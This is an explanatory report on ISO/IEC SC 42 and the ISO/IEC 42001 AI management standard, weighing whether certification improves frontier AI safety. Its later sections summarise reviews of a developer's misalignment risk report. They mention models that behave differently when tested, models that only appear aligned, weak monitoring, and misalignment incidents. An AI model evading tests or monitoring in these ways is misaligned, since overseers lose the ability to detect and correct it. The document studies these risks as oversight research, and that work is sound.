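# ISO/IEC SC 42 and the ISO/IEC 42001 AI management standard: how much they contribute to AI safety

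## The committee and the kind of standard it wrote

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the international committee that writes standards for artificial intelligence. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers how an organisation should manage the AI it develops, sells or uses. A company can hire an outside auditor to confirm that it meets the standard, and some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have done so. It is much less clear whether this makes their systems safer.

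ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva that dates from 1947 and has members in more than 170 countries, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, the committee's catalogue page on the website of the retailer iTeh Standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, while ISO covers most other fields. Both cover information technology, so they work on it through a shared body, Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1). SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1. It writes consensus standards, which a recognised body approves through a formal procedure and which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

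JTC 1 voted to create SC 42 in Vladivostok in October 2017. The paper that IEC (2017) circulated for ratification gives the reasons: more products now used AI, regulators had begun to take an interest, and new standards would be necessary for "widespread acceptance" of the technology. Eighteen national bodies backed the resolution, including those of the United States, China and Russia, and none opposed it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) took the secretariat, which is the office that circulates drafts and runs the ballots. Wael Diab, an American, became chair. China offered to host the first meeting, which took place in Beijing in April 2018. JTC 1 suggested that the new committee work on foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness, societal concerns and big data. The list did not include safety in the sense of preventing catastrophes, but it would have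 been unusual to include it in 2017.

ANSI still holds the secretariat, and Diab's term as chair runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO's page for the committee. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members (countries that take part and vote), 16 observers and 6 published standards. By September 2025 the committee had 49 participating members, 26 observers, more than 800 experts, 40 published standards and another 61 projects in progress, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). iTeh's catalogue now lists 45 published standards. Some of these are technical reports that only survey a subject, so the count overstates the number of documents anyone could comply with. The hosts of the seventeenth plenary, held in Singapore in April 2026, expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions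 new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

### How a standard gets made

A project usually starts when a national body proposes it and the other members vote to take it on. National bodies then nominate experts to a working group, which writes the text. The draft goes to the whole committee for comments, often in several rounds. Consensus here means that no important party still firmly opposes the text after the committee has tried to deal with its objections.

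The committee's draft then goes to ISO's national members for a vote. At least 75% of those voting must approve it, and the final draft must meet the same threshold in a confirmation vote, according to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2026). Each country has one vote, so Ireland's counts as much as the United States'. Ireland also supplies the convenors of two of SC 42's five main working groups, including the foundational standards group, which drafted ISO/IEC 42001. Companies have no vote of their own, but they take part by sending employees as experts through a national body.

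Until recently, each project followed an 18-, 24- or 36-month track. ISO (2026) announced in May 2026 that a single 36-month limit for reaching approval would replace these tracks on 5 October. International standards can get one extension of up to 12 months, and a project that misses its deadline lapses automatically. The proposal ballot can also be cut from 12 weeks to 8. For SC 42, the new limit is close to the time its main documents already took.

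ISO/IEC 42001 is a fair example, taking about 38 months from project plan to publication. In Tokyo in October 2019, SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management standard (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The committee approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and the project plan that October. The last vote, on the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023), ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023. The first edition, 51 pages long, came out on 18 December (IEC, 2023).

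In 2019 and 2020 the committee decided what sort of document it wanted, before most people had used a large language model and before any government had an office for testing one. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the project was two years old. The drafters still had another year to react, and a general text about managing AI applies to a chatbot as much as to a credit-scoring model.

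That first edition is still current. European standards bodies adopted the 2023 text as a European standard in March 2026, as Standards.ie's listing *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) shows, and in mid-2026 ISO's site listed a guide to implementing it, ISO/IEC 42003, as a newly registered project. A revision seems some way off. The 2025 plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 calls for the foundational working group to assess a "possible revision" of its existing work within 36 months, or by about September 2028. If the group used all of that time and the revision then took the full 36 months, a second edition would appear in 2031. These are outer limits, and the committee could move faster if its members wanted to. The same plan lists a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) for a different working group to work on in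 five or more years.

### Products, tests and management systems

Standards serve quite different purposes, and much of the confusion about ISO/IEC 42001 comes from mistaking it for a different kind of standard.

A product standard sets properties that a product must have. In July, ISO (2026) listed a proposal on safety requirements for the direct-current connection between an electric car and its charger. An engineer with the right equipment can test whether a charger meets such requirements. A test-method standard sets how to measure something but not what result is good enough. The same list includes a method for determining the gold content of jewellery with hydroquinone. Two laboratories that follow it should get the same figure for the same ring, but whether the ring has enough gold is up to the law or the buyer.

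A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation makes policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks, checks its own work and corrects what goes wrong. The model for the whole family is ISO 9001, on quality management. A chair factory that meets ISO 9001 has quality objectives, records how far it meets them, investigates its failures and tries to improve. Its chairs may still be mediocre, because ISO 9001 has no requirements for the chairs themselves. ISO/IEC 27001 applies the same approach to information security and adds an annex of security measures. A company picks the measures its risk assessment calls for and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. ISO/IEC 42001 follows this pattern closely for AI, including the annex.

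SC 42 has also written test methods. iTeh's catalogue includes documents on measuring how well a machine-learning model classifies things, and on using mathematical proof to assess whether a neural network is robust. Singapore's proposal at the April 2026 plenary, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would standardise benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. IMDA and EnterpriseSG, the two government agencies that hosted the meeting, say the aim is to make test results reproducible and comparable. That would be useful for measuring safety, but the committee has published very little on how safe a model has to be. Its early survey of trustworthiness in AI excludes the specification of "levels of trustworthiness" from its scope.

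A decent argument for working on the organisation first is that AI changes faster than a committee can draft standards. A fixed technical test may be out of date when it is published, while a duty to assess risks and act on them applies to whatever the company builds next. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia made roughly this case to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, saying that prescriptive regimes such as the EU's AI Act struggle to keep pace and that standards had given Synthesia structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. The drawback of this flexibility is that two companies can meet the same management-system standard with products that differ greatly in safety, because each has decided for itself which risks are acceptable.

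Three companion documents fill in parts of the scheme:

- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risks specific to AI and on fitting that work into an organisation's other activities.
- ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals and society.
- ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, contains requirements for the auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

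Guidance, in this vocabulary, is advice. A company cannot fail an audit against ISO/IEC 23894 in the way it can against ISO/IEC 42001.

### Who certifies whom

ISO publishes and sells the standard but, as CEPA points out, doesn't inspect companies or award certificates. A phrase like "ISO-certified AI" is therefore misleading, because ISO doesn't issue the certificate and the certificate covers a management system, not an AI model.

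A company sets up its management system, decides which products and departments to have certified, and chooses and pays a certification body, a private auditing firm. The auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and sample its records to see whether the system exists and whether people follow it. If they are satisfied, the firm issues a certificate for the stated scope, normally for three years with a shorter check every year.

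Accreditation bodies, usually national ones, examine the certification bodies that carry out audits and approve them to certify against a particular standard. They can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria, which adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for management-system auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 came out 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so auditors who started early had only the general rules and drafts to work from. According to CEPA, the UK Accreditation Service approved its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026. BSI is also Britain's member of ISO, so it casts the British vote on SC 42's drafts and, through a separate arm, sells audits against the finished standard. This arrangement is old and not specific to AI.

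Accreditation is also optional. An auditing firm without it can still sell certificates, so customers have to look for the accreditation body's mark to tell the difference. Even a certificate with the mark shows only that a competent outsider looked at how the company runs its AI work and found that it met the requirements, and the process doesn't require anyone to test a model.

### Frontier AI and what its developers already do

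Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, built by developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It may have abilities that could cause severe harm to the public. The usual example is helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and another is breaking into critical computer systems. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance, the way the maker of a tool for sorting job applications more or less can, and may discover what the model can do only by testing it after training.

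These developers began writing their own rules before ISO/IEC 42001 came out. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. Anthropic published one in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its framework on 18 December 2023, the day ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. The details differ, but the frameworks work in much the same way. The developer describes a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and tests new models against that threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer commits to stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or filters on its answers, and to holding the model back until they are in place.

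A frontier safety framework addresses particular models and dangers, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. But the developer writes its own framework and can change it, and no accredited auditor certifies that the developer follows it. The standard could help with this if an auditor asked to see the test results the framework calls for and the record of who approved the release. A developer could also get its certificate for how it documents its decisions, while making the same decisions it would have made anyway. The question is whether following the standard changes what a frontier developer builds or releases. Better records wouldn't be evidence that it does, but a delayed release, an extra safeguard or an additional test would be, if it wouldn't have happened otherwise.

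## What the text requires and what it leaves to the company

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 use the same numbering, because ISO gives all its management-system standards the same headings and much of the same wording. The clauses follow a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, so a company already certified for information security will find most of this familiar.

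### From scope to correction

Clause 4 requires the company to work out which laws, contracts and outside parties bear on its AI, decide whether it is a developer, a supplier, a user or some mix of these, and set the boundaries of its management system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) lets the company set these boundaries itself, as long as it considers its circumstances and writes the result down. The clause also requires the company to determine whether climate change is relevant to it, but no clause requires the same for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. ISO puts the climate line in all its management-system standards, so it isn't evidence of what SC 42's experts were worried about.

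Clause 5 makes top management responsible for writing an AI policy, providing resources and assigning roles. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system, but it does not have to include one to safety.

Most of what matters for safety is in clause 6. The company must first set its risk criteria, the levels and rules that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The text gives no values for these criteria and no list of risks that are always unacceptable. The standard defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. A note allows a company to use a narrower definition, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51 (a guide to writing safety into standards), which defines risk in terms of harm.

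Three pieces of work then depend on the criteria:

- **Risk assessment (6.1.2).** The company identifies risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. It estimates what each could do to the company, to individuals and to societies, and how likely it is "where applicable". It then compares the results with its criteria and ranks them. Repeated assessments must produce consistent, valid and comparable results, which is about as close as the clause gets to a requirement on the quality of the evidence.
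- **Risk treatment (6.1.3).** The company chooses what to do about each risk and which controls it needs, and checks its choice against Annex A in case it has missed something. It writes a treatment plan, and designated managers must approve both the plan and the risk that remains.
- **Impact assessment (6.1.4).** The company determines how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It documents the result and considers it in the risk assessment. Whether anyone outside sees the result is up to the company.

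The impact assessment is probably the most useful of these requirements for frontier AI. Helping someone make a biological weapon is clearly a foreseeable misuse of a model with strong biology capabilities, and a developer that had never considered it would struggle to show that it conforms to the standard.

Clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans and repeat its assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. A new model would normally count as a significant change, but the company decides whether it does.

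Clause 9 requires the company to monitor its results and run internal audits, using its own staff or hired outsiders, provided they are impartial. Top management then reviews the whole system. When someone finds a nonconformity, clause 10 requires the company to correct it, look for the cause, act to stop it recurring and check that the action worked. A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, so a harmful event isn't necessarily one. If a model helps someone plan an attack, and the company had assessed and accepted that risk, the attack should prompt the company to reassess the risk but doesn't by itself count as a nonconformity.

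### The annexes

In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) counts 38 controls in Annex A, grouped under nine objectives. They cover policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of an AI system, data, information for outsiders, responsible use, and dealings with suppliers and customers. One control in the life-cycle group, the largest, requires the company to define how it will verify and validate a system and by what criteria. Another requires a deployment plan and a check, before release, that the system meets the company's own requirements. None of the controls specifies a dangerous capability, a particular test or a pass mark.

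The company records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. It can also add its own controls, so a frontier developer could list the safeguards from its frontier safety framework, such as filters on answers about pathogens or tighter security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An auditor could then ask about those specific safeguards. This seems the most promising way for the standard to affect frontier safety, but it depends on the developer choosing to list the safeguards.

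Annex B takes up about half of the document and gives guidance on implementing the controls. The company has to consider this guidance but doesn't have to follow it. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, including models that drift over time and models whose workings nobody can explain. Annex D briefly discusses using the standard in different sectors.

### One finding, two decisions

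Suppose two frontier developers, Alder and Birch, each have a new model to test. The companies and figures here are invented. Both run the same trial, in which people without biology training try to write a plan for producing a dangerous pathogen. Half have only web search, and the other half also have the model. Experts score the plans out of 100. At both companies the average is 20 with web search alone and 32 with the model, so each model gives some help, though nowhere near enough for a working plan.

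The companies had set different criteria before the trial, and they end up with different decisions.

| What the company must document | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | Unacceptable if novices with the model average 50 or more | Unacceptable if the model adds more than 5 points |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | Misuse by amateurs is foreseeable and could kill many people | The same |
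| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | 32 is below 50, so the risk is acceptable | A gain of 12 is above 5, so the risk is unacceptable |
| Treatment plan (6.1.3) | Release with filters and monitoring of accounts | Hold the model back, retrain it and test again |
| Statement of applicability (6.1.3) | Adds filters and monitoring to the Annex A controls, with reasons | Adds limits on internal access, with reasons |
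| Approval (6.1.3) | A designated executive accepts the remaining risk of release | A designated executive approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk of internal use |

Both could conform to the standard, since each has criteria, an assessment that applies them, a plan based on that assessment and a manager's approval. An auditor would have no basis in clauses 4 to 10 for preferring a limit of 5 points' gain to a limit of 50 points overall.

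Alder could still fail the audit if it picked the limit of 50 after seeing the score and kept no record of why, or if it listed the filters but never switched them on. If only five people took part in the trial, an auditor could reasonably ask whether the result is "valid". An auditor could also ask why Alder wrote "could kill many people" in one document and "acceptable" in another. Alder could answer that a plan scoring 32 doesn't work, and a coherent answer is enough. Next year it could raise the limit to 70, document the change and still conform.

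If a company had Birch's criteria and made Alder's decision, it would violate the standard, because releasing a model against its own written limit, with no treatment and no approval, is a nonconformity. Commercial pressure could well push a developer into that, so the check is useful, though how useful depends on the limit the developer wrote down.

### What the developers' own frameworks add

Frontier safety frameworks contain limits like Alder's and Birch's. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO's standards on risk: ISO 31000 (general risk management), ISO/IEC 23894 (AI risk management) and Guide 51. It also draws in places on the medical-device standard ISO 14971. It expressly excludes ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of a management system.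 Much of what it found probably applies to the risk clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 too, since they follow a similar sequence and refer to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance, but this is an inference from the paper, not one of its findings.

The companies' frameworks are much more concrete than the standards. Meta's, for instance, links its thresholds to stopping development, withholding a model or releasing it. Anthropic and Microsoft first run a quick check for warning signs and evaluate the model more deeply if they find any, a practice that general risk standards rarely include. The frameworks also describe safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release, that hardly appear in the AI risk standards, and some provide for outside testing.

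Some frameworks also have channels for reporting serious incidents, which Ziosi and colleagues did not find explicitly in ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 or Guide 51. ISO/IEC 42001 does somewhat better than those three standards because its Annex A has controls for staff to report concerns, for outsiders to report harm and for the company to tell users about incidents.

The ISO standards are stronger than most frameworks on how to reason about risk. They define risk, while most frameworks leave the definition implicit. They call for a systematic search for risks, where many frameworks mainly analyse a list fixed in advance. They also require a company, when setting its risk criteria, to consider how it will measure consequences and likelihood. The frameworks seldom explain why a threshold is where it is, or how a test score translates into the chance and severity of real harm. It's often unclear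 whether the same tier means the same level of risk for biology as for hacking. Neither Alder nor Birch has estimated how much more likely an attack becomes when the average score rises from 20 to 32. An ISO-style process would push them to make that estimate, though the words "where applicable" in ISO/IEC 42001 could let them avoid it.

Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the accepted limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. That limit appears in guidance from the US aviation regulator, while ISO 31000 gives no comparable number. If a developer combined its own framework with the ISO process, its thresholds would be better argued and easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

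There are also gaps that neither kind of document fills. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow AI (systems built for a particular task). The usual procedure starts from a system's intended use, which works poorly for a general-purpose model. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't go through misuse scenarios systematically. This weakens the impact assessment in 6.1.4, which depends on the company's ability to foresee misuse.

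The 2026 paper distinguishes three kinds of problem: those where scientists don't yet agree, those where frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. A standards committee can probably help with poor implementation. It can't do much about missing science, and a standard written too early might lock in the wrong method. Hadrien Pouget and Ranj Zuhdi compared AI practice with more mature product standards in a 2024 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They looked at healthcare among other fields, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and found gaps in the standards and guidance for AI.

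### Why Europe wrote its own standard

The EU's AI Act relies on standards to turn legal duties into working procedures, so the EU had a practical reason to assess ISO/IEC 42001. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act". It adds that some of the standard's clauses are relevant and that new European standards could refer to them. The brief does not represent the Commission's official position.

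Their objections are to international AI standards in general. One is that these standards tend to protect the aims of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. This is only partly fair to ISO/IEC 42001, which does require a company to assess consequences for individuals and societies. But the risks the company has to look for are risks to its own AI objectives. If safety isn't one of those objectives, harm to strangers is covered mainly by the impact assessment, and the company only has to "consider" the results. The other objection, that the standards cover the organisation while the Act covers the product, is correct.

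Europe has its own standard, EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, announced its publication in July 2026 as the first standard in support of the Act (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That made it a harmonised standard, which is one written at the Commission's request and cited in support of a law. Providers that follow it get a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume they meet the matching legal duties. Following ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption, even in its European edition.

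The law firm CMS compared the draft of EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001 in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. According to CMS, the draft focused on the conformity of each AI system and used "quality" to mean compliance with rules that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft required providers to validate a system before putting it on the market, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, for example within ten days of a death. The draft text, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which excludes the "positive" risks of ISO/IEC 42001. An annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so that a company that follows one standard can adapt its management system to the other.

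EN 18286 is still a management standard, though it focuses much more closely on the product and the people it affects. In the draft, the provider writes its own test plans and acceptance criteria, so it still chooses many of the numbers. Even the JRC researchers doubted that a standard could prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system.

It was also published late, only a few weeks before the duties it supports were due to apply from August 2026. Dhiman explains that EU lawmakers have since postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that score credit applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the delayed preparation of standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

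Even when those duties apply, EN 18286 will have little direct effect on frontier models. The Commission's request for standards covered high-risk systems, which the Act defines largely by their use, and left out the separate duties for general-purpose models. EN 18286 therefore covers a frontier model only as part of a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants. For the most capable models, the EU has a Code of Practice under which developers write their own "Safety and Security Frameworks". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A company that has already assigned roles under clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42001 would have done some of this work.

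Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly reply that nobody meant it as a product safety rule. Dhiman says it governs an organisation's processes and leaves context, contract or law to define high or unacceptable risk. On this view, the JRC found a mismatch with the AI Act rather than a defect in the standard. The flexibility has also been useful, since a company can apply clauses published in 2023 to AI agents and safeguards that hardly existed then.

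This is a good defence of leaving out particular techniques, but a weaker one of leaving out limits on risk, which go out of date less quickly. A rule against releasing a model that gives amateurs substantial help towards a biological weapon would have made sense in 2023 and still would. If a government adopted such a rule, ISO/IEC 42001 could help to carry it out, since the company's policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. Alder would then need to show that a gain of 12 points is not substantial help, and could no longer rely on a limit it had chosen itself.

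## What certificates and outcome studies show

According to CEPA, six large AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates: AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. It's hard to say how many other organisations do. ISO surveys certificates annually, but the figures in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) cover 16 standards and don't include ISO/IEC 42001. The standards covered range from ISO 9001, with 1,474,118 certificates, to a quality standard for the oil and gas industry, with 26.

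### Who holds a certificate, and for what

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. Google Cloud followed on 18 December (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). Anthropic (2025) announced its own on 13 January 2025, and Microsoft's came in March 2025, according to Bell (2025) in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. The auditing firm Schellman certified Anthropic, IBM and AWS (the last confirmed by AWS's FAQ page). Microsoft used another firm, Mastermind.

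The published scopes differ a good deal. They come from AWS, Google Cloud (*ISO/IEC 42001*), Microsoft (*ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*), OpenAI (*Security & privacy*), and Gauthier and Leist (*IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). The trade publication Enterprise AI World reported Microsoft's additional certification.

| Company | Published scope | Does it include training? | Does it include the company's own use of its models? |
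|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, as announced in 2024 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; also Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Not stated | Not stated |
| IBM | Granite language models | Probably, since the scope is a family of models | Not stated |
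| OpenAI | "consumer and business AI products and models" | Probably, since OpenAI is certified as a producer | Not stated |
| Anthropic | No scope in the announcement | Probably, since the announcement mentions design and development | Not stated |

OpenAI's scope is the broadest of these. It covers the company "as an AI producer and AI provider". In SC 42's vocabulary, a producer designs, develops and tests AI systems, and a provider supplies them. A producer's work would normally include training models. Using a model inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments, is a separate activity that OpenAI's short description doesn't mention. Anthropic lists its certificate in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work, which suggests an emphasis on what it sells but doesn't show what the auditors covered.

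A developer can run a frontier AI model on its own systems, with access to its code and research, before any customer sees it. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claim that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. If Anthropic is right, a certificate limited to products sold would leave out the more dangerous setting.

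Readers may find answers to some of these questions in the full certificates. Google's is in an international register, Microsoft puts its certificate and audit report on a portal, and Anthropic supplies its documents on request. Other public listings add little. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the certificate's date but not its scope. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products fall under several security and privacy standards but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

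ServiceNow, a business software company, publishes more than this. Its scope statement covers the agents and tools that make up its AI, its roles as producer and provider, and the version and date of its statement of applicability. Frontier developers could easily do the same. Publishing the statement of applicability itself would be even more useful, since it would show whether they had submitted the safeguards from their frontier safety frameworks to an auditor.

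### What the auditors look at

Auditors see only a sample of a company's records, and a sample can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a company released 40 models and updates in a year, two of them without the required approval, and the auditors pick six releases at random. They have about a 72% chance of missing both. A good auditor would choose the riskiest releases instead of picking at random, but a clean audit still doesn't rule out exceptions like these.

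The auditing firm EY CertifyPoint warns of the "inherent limitations of sample-based certification assessments" on a certificate it issued to Google Cloud for a standard other than ISO/IEC 42001. It also disclaims any assurance about the performance of the certified organisation.

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for the auditors themselves, is fairly strict about experience in auditing and less so about AI. Under the text that ISO (2025) published, each auditor needs:

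- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits, gained in the last five years.

The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, understand machine learning and have enough expertise for the systems it is auditing. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed. These are sensible requirements for auditing a bank's fraud detector, but they don't specifically include experience in testing for biological or cyber capabilities, or in identifying a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. A certification body would have to work out for itself, under its general duty to match the team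 to the client, that auditing a frontier developer requires people with such experience.

The client chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a commercial reason to keep the client happy. ISO/IEC 42006 limits this conflict of interest without removing it. A certification body may not sell its clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under the name "inspection", or outsource the certification audit. It must also have insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. But a company that dislikes a strict auditor can still look for another one when its contract ends.

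Confidentiality also limits what a certificate shows. Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. It then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access. This rule is reasonable and gives auditors some leverage, but outsiders usually see only the certificate, so they can't tell what the client withheld or how hard the auditors pushed for access. The certificate must also carry a statement that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products.

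The published results are uniformly good. Gauthier and Leist write that IBM finished the process in under three months with zero nonconformities, and AWS reported that its first follow-up audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. Both companies may run their AI work well, or a large company with experience of similar audits may find this one easy to pass. The announcements don't help distinguish between these explanations, partly because a company that failed would be unlikely to announce it.

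### Judging a claim about safety

An outside reviewer can also start from the developer's conclusion and check whether it is true. METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models, did this with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had.

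In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) asked whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that it was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

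These criticisms are serious because the reason the reviewers found most convincing, limited capability, should weaken as models improve. But Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

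METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

An ISO auditor would check that Anthropic had compared its results with its threshold and that the right person had approved the decision, as with the invented companies Alder and Birch. METR examined whether Anthropic had drawn the right conclusion from the comparison, which a company can get wrong even if all its records are in order.

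None of this is evidence that Anthropic's certification failed. Schellman certified a management system, not the claim that misalignment risk is low, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear whether the audit covered the risk report. Certification and reviews like METR's could also support each other. ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk assessments to produce "valid" results, so an auditor could ask Anthropic what it had done about METR's criticisms. METR's reviews may already have prompted Anthropic to act. After reviewing the February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published an updated review as well as the original, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

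A certification body would struggle to do METR's job now, even with better staff. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for auditing in the usual sense. Companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and it's hard to tell whether a model is aligned or has only been trained to do well on alignment tests. An auditor needs an agreed criterion to audit against. METR instead gave its own judgement and published its reasons, which is slower and less repeatable but probably the best anyone can do for now.

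Cotra also writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of misalignment incidents. This would count in favour of ISO/IEC 42001 if the standard had caused it, but Cotra's account points to the incidents as the cause.

### What an older standard did for workplace injuries

No published study appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm. The standard is three years old, few companies have held a certificate for long, and there is no agreed count of AI harms for comparing them. The closest evidence comes from older management-system standards. Those for workplace safety are useful because injuries are a direct measure of harm.

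OHSAS 18001 was a workplace safety standard that companies used from 1999 until ISO 45001 replaced it. It worked much like ISO/IEC 42001, with certification by outside firms, and it set no maximum injury rate. If it still made workplaces safer, the lack of fixed limits in ISO/IEC 42001 would be a weaker objection.

The best evidence that certification made workplaces safer comes from *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024). The study combined records from certification companies with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. It used these to test whether safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification (a selection effect) and whether certification made workplaces safer (a treatment effect). It found both effects, with injury and illness cases falling by about 20% after certification.

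Workplaces that certify may already have been safer than others, so comparing the two groups afterwards can greatly overstate the standard's effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that workplaces that go on to certify have 4 injuries a year beforehand, while others have 6, and that certification cuts the 4 to 3.2. The standard's effect is a 20% reduction, but someone who compared only the final figures would find 47% fewer injuries at the certified workplaces and might credit the standard with all of it. A comparison of AI developers would have the same problem. Anthropic published its frontier safety framework 16 months before it announced its certificate, so a good safety record afterwards could easily reflect practices it already had.

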